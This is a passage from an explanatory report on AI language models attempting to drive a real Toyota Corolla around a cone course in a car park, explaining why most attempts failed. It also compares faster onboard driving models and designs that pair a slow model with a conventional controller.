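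A quick response was not enough to do well. Sol answered almost as fast as Astra but never passed the first corner, while Fable was the slowest and came second. The ranking is uncertain because each model had only one trial, and its attempts were not independent, since it could remember the earlier ones. Astra's success shows that a general-purpose model can finish such a course, but not how often it would. The models also ran in different applications, with Astra and Sol in Codex, Fable in Claude Code and Grok in Cursor, which may have affected their speed and decisions.

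### Why the other attempts failed

Most of the failures began when a model misread the cones. At the first corner, a diagonal row of cones marked the left edge of the lane, and the models misjudged which side of the row the lane was on. Both edges were visible in the images, so the error was one of interpretation. Sol wrongly treated a cone's colour as a sign of which edge it marked. On its first attempt, Grok drove straight into the cones and afterwards wrote that the car was wider than it looked on camera, although the prompt had included a warning about this.

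The two failed attempts that got furthest, Astra's first and Fable's third, both ended at the right turn near the middle of the course. Astra treated the car as lined up too early, straightened the wheel and commanded a speed of 1.5 m/s. By the time it commanded full right steering, the car didn't have enough room to turn. Fable began the turn at 1.2 m/s with only 30% steering, which was too little.

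Old images contributed to several failures. Fable sent that last command 20 seconds after its last image. Grok's final command on its second attempt came 17 seconds after its last image, and the car rolled 7.4 m in that time. On Fable's second attempt, one decision relied on an image that was 55 seconds old, but this did less harm because the car had moved only 2.1 m since then. Fable's commands often ran out, and the car stood still while Fable computed its next one, so the car was moving for only 15% of that attempt.

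Stopping the car while the model processes an image keeps the image from going out of date, but makes the car harder to control when it starts again. The Corolla's power steering turned the wheel only once the car was rolling. The wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a steering change from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving.

The car also tended to start too fast. While it was stationary, Toyota's part of the openpilot software kept adding up the difference between the requested and actual acceleration. When the car moved, this accumulated difference pushed it past the target speed. The first command from a standstill was for 0.8 to 1.5 m/s, but the car reached 1.6 to 2.4 m/s. A model that kept stopping therefore got more speed and less steering than it requested each time the car started moving. In the most extreme case, Sol requested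 1 m/s on its third attempt, and the car crossed the cones at 2.8 m/s.

The models could have avoided these problems by replacing each command before it ran out, but they rarely did. Astra did so for 4 of 30 commands, Sol for 1 of 6, and Fable and Grok for none.

Some mistakes were also impossible to correct in time because the car could not turn sharply enough under the models' control. A request for 100% steering was supposed to turn the steering wheel by 180°, but typically turned it only about 130°. This gave the car a turning radius of about 16 m, and a person steering by hand could turn much more tightly. The failures therefore came from the car's limits as well as the models' decisions.

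### Learning how the car responds

The models had to discover some of these limits for themselves. The prompt told them that a 90° turn at full steering and 1 m/s would take about 60 seconds. With a radius of 16 m, the distance is

½π × 16 m ≈ 25 m

so the turn should take about 25 seconds. The figure in the prompt came from an earlier test that began from a standstill, and it made the car seem much less manoeuvrable than it was during the trial.

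Measured steering helped the models correct such expectations. The researchers first let the models specify curves and distances in metres, but they judged these poorly from images. Percentages were easier to use because `observe` reported the actual steering on the same scale as the command. On its first attempt, Sol noted that the measured steering was only about 1% two seconds after its command, so it could tell that the car was responding slowly rather than conclude that it had chosen the wrong direction.

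A lesson from one corner may not suit the next. After its second attempt, Fable noted that eight seconds at full steering had turned the car far more than expected, and it planned to use 30% by default. It still used full steering at the start of its third attempt, which got it past the first corner. But it then chose 30% for the turn where it failed, perhaps because of the earlier lesson.

Astra made the most useful correction. After its first attempt, it recognized that at 1 to 1.5 m/s the car travelled several metres during the seconds Astra spent thinking, and it proposed driving more slowly near bends. On its second attempt, it never requested more than 0.8 m/s. It called `observe` about once every 10 seconds instead of every 6, but the car covered only about 4.1 m between observations, compared with 5.2 m before. The total number of calls rose from 13 to 33 because the attempt lasted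 much longer. Astra had already seen the first half of the course, so its improvement can't all be due to better control.

Grok and Sol also diagnosed their mistakes correctly, but their driving changed little. Grok wrote that it should replace each command while several seconds remained on it. On its next attempt, every command again came after the car had stopped. Sol began its third attempt by saying that the cones' colours were irrelevant and correctly identifying the row of cones as the left edge. It then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and failed in the same place as before.

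This gap between knowing the right action and carrying it out limits how much reflection can help. DiLu's written corrections improved its driving in simulation, where the model only had to choose an action from a short list. In the Corolla, the model also had to turn the correction into the right steering, speed and timing.

### The same delay on a motorway

Astra's median response time was 4.9 seconds. At the 0.8 m/s it used on its successful attempt, the car covers

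4.9 s × 0.8 m/s ≈ 4 m

in that time, which is less than its own length. On a motorway, it would cover

4.9 s × 30 m/s = 147 m

Suppose the car is following another at 30 m/s with a two-second gap, or 60 m, and the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s². After 4.9 seconds, the car ahead has travelled 87 m and the one behind, which has not yet started to brake, has travelled 147 m, closing the gap completely.

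The real delay could be longer. Astra's motion commands were typically 10 to 12 seconds apart, because it often called `observe` in between. A car at 30 m/s covers 300 m in 10 seconds. Slowing down solved the problem in the car park, but driving at walking pace on a motorway would itself be dangerous.

### Driving models that respond faster

Models built for driving can respond much faster. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes the earlier Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres and that developers can use to train smaller models for cars. In November 2026, NVIDIA released its own smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, for its DRIVE AGX Thor car computer. An AI-generated summary published with the announcement gives the delay from camera image to planned path as 160 to 190 milliseconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 5 to 6 m in that time, only slightly farther than the Corolla travelled at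 walking pace while Astra was processing.

Part of the speed comes from the model's small size. Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声*, a Chinese trade report on the release, lists about 2.45 billion parameters in the vision-language part and 0.2 billion in the part that produces the path. The much larger Alpamayo 2 Super generated the explanations used to train the smaller model. The public training data contain about 3.7 million of these explanations and 115,000 hours of video.

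The model also saves time in routine driving by outputting a short marker instead of a written explanation, though it still processes the camera images and plans a path. In complicated traffic, it writes out how the situation affects its decision. The delay may therefore be longest when there is least time to spare, so an onboard system still needs a deadline and a fallback, as in Prahlad and colleagues' design.

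Each plan covers the next 6.4 seconds and specifies acceleration and curvature every tenth of a second. With a delay of 0.19 seconds, only the first 3% of a plan is out of date when it arrives. DriveAgent-R1's plans, by contrast, were mostly out of date by the time they were ready.

A model can respond quickly and still drive unsafely. Leiphone reports that in 875 simulated scenes in AlpaSim, each driven three times, the model averaged only about 15 km for each collision it caused or departure from the road, even after closed-loop training. The scenes may have been harder than ordinary driving, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the distance human drivers cover between collisions, but it gives no reason to think the model is as safe as a person.

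### A fast controller and a slow model

Another solution is to keep the large, slow model but take it out of the fast control loop. Du and Chan recommend letting it choose settings every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller calculates the actual commands many times a second:

command = κ(current state, θ)

Here κ is the controller and θ is the model's latest settings, such as a target speed or following distance. The settings stay the same until the model produces new ones, but the measured state keeps changing. If the model has set a two-second gap and the car ahead brakes, the controller can slow the car without waiting for the model. If a call to the model fails, the controller continues with the old settings.

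Several driving systems divide the work in a similar way. In LanguageMPC, one of the systems in Du and Chan's survey, the language model's decisions adjust the parameters of a predictive controller. In DriveVLM, which *DrivingBench* cites as an earlier approach, a vision-language model proposes a rough path and a conventional planner refines it. Other designs run the heavy reasoning on a remote server and keep urgent reactions in the vehicle, so a lost connection doesn't leave the car without control.

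This arrangement also makes stability easier to analyse. If δ is the difference between the model's settings and the ideal ones, then for a suitable controller

change in command ≤ L × |δ|

where L measures how strongly the controller reacts to a change in its settings. A controller that stays stable under small disturbances will then keep the car close to the intended behaviour. How close depends on the size of the model's errors and on the time between its answers. Du and Chan call this a template for designing such systems, not a theorem, because engineers still have to show that the errors are limited. Ordinary software can help by restricting the settings, for instance by refusing any following gap shorter than two seconds.

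A valid setting can still be wrong. If the model chooses a target speed of 30 m/s and the road ahead turns out to be icy, the controller may hold that speed accurately until the model changes it. The controller also can't make all of the model's decisions, so although it can stop the car at a blocked lane, the car may have to wait several seconds for the model to find a way round, as with AutoAgent0.

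A controller that is stable with each of two settings may become unstable if the language model keeps switching between them. Du and Chan note that researchers have hardly analysed this risk. Calling the model only when the situation has changed by more than a set amount can reduce unnecessary switching, but if that threshold is too high, the car could keep driving with outdated settings.
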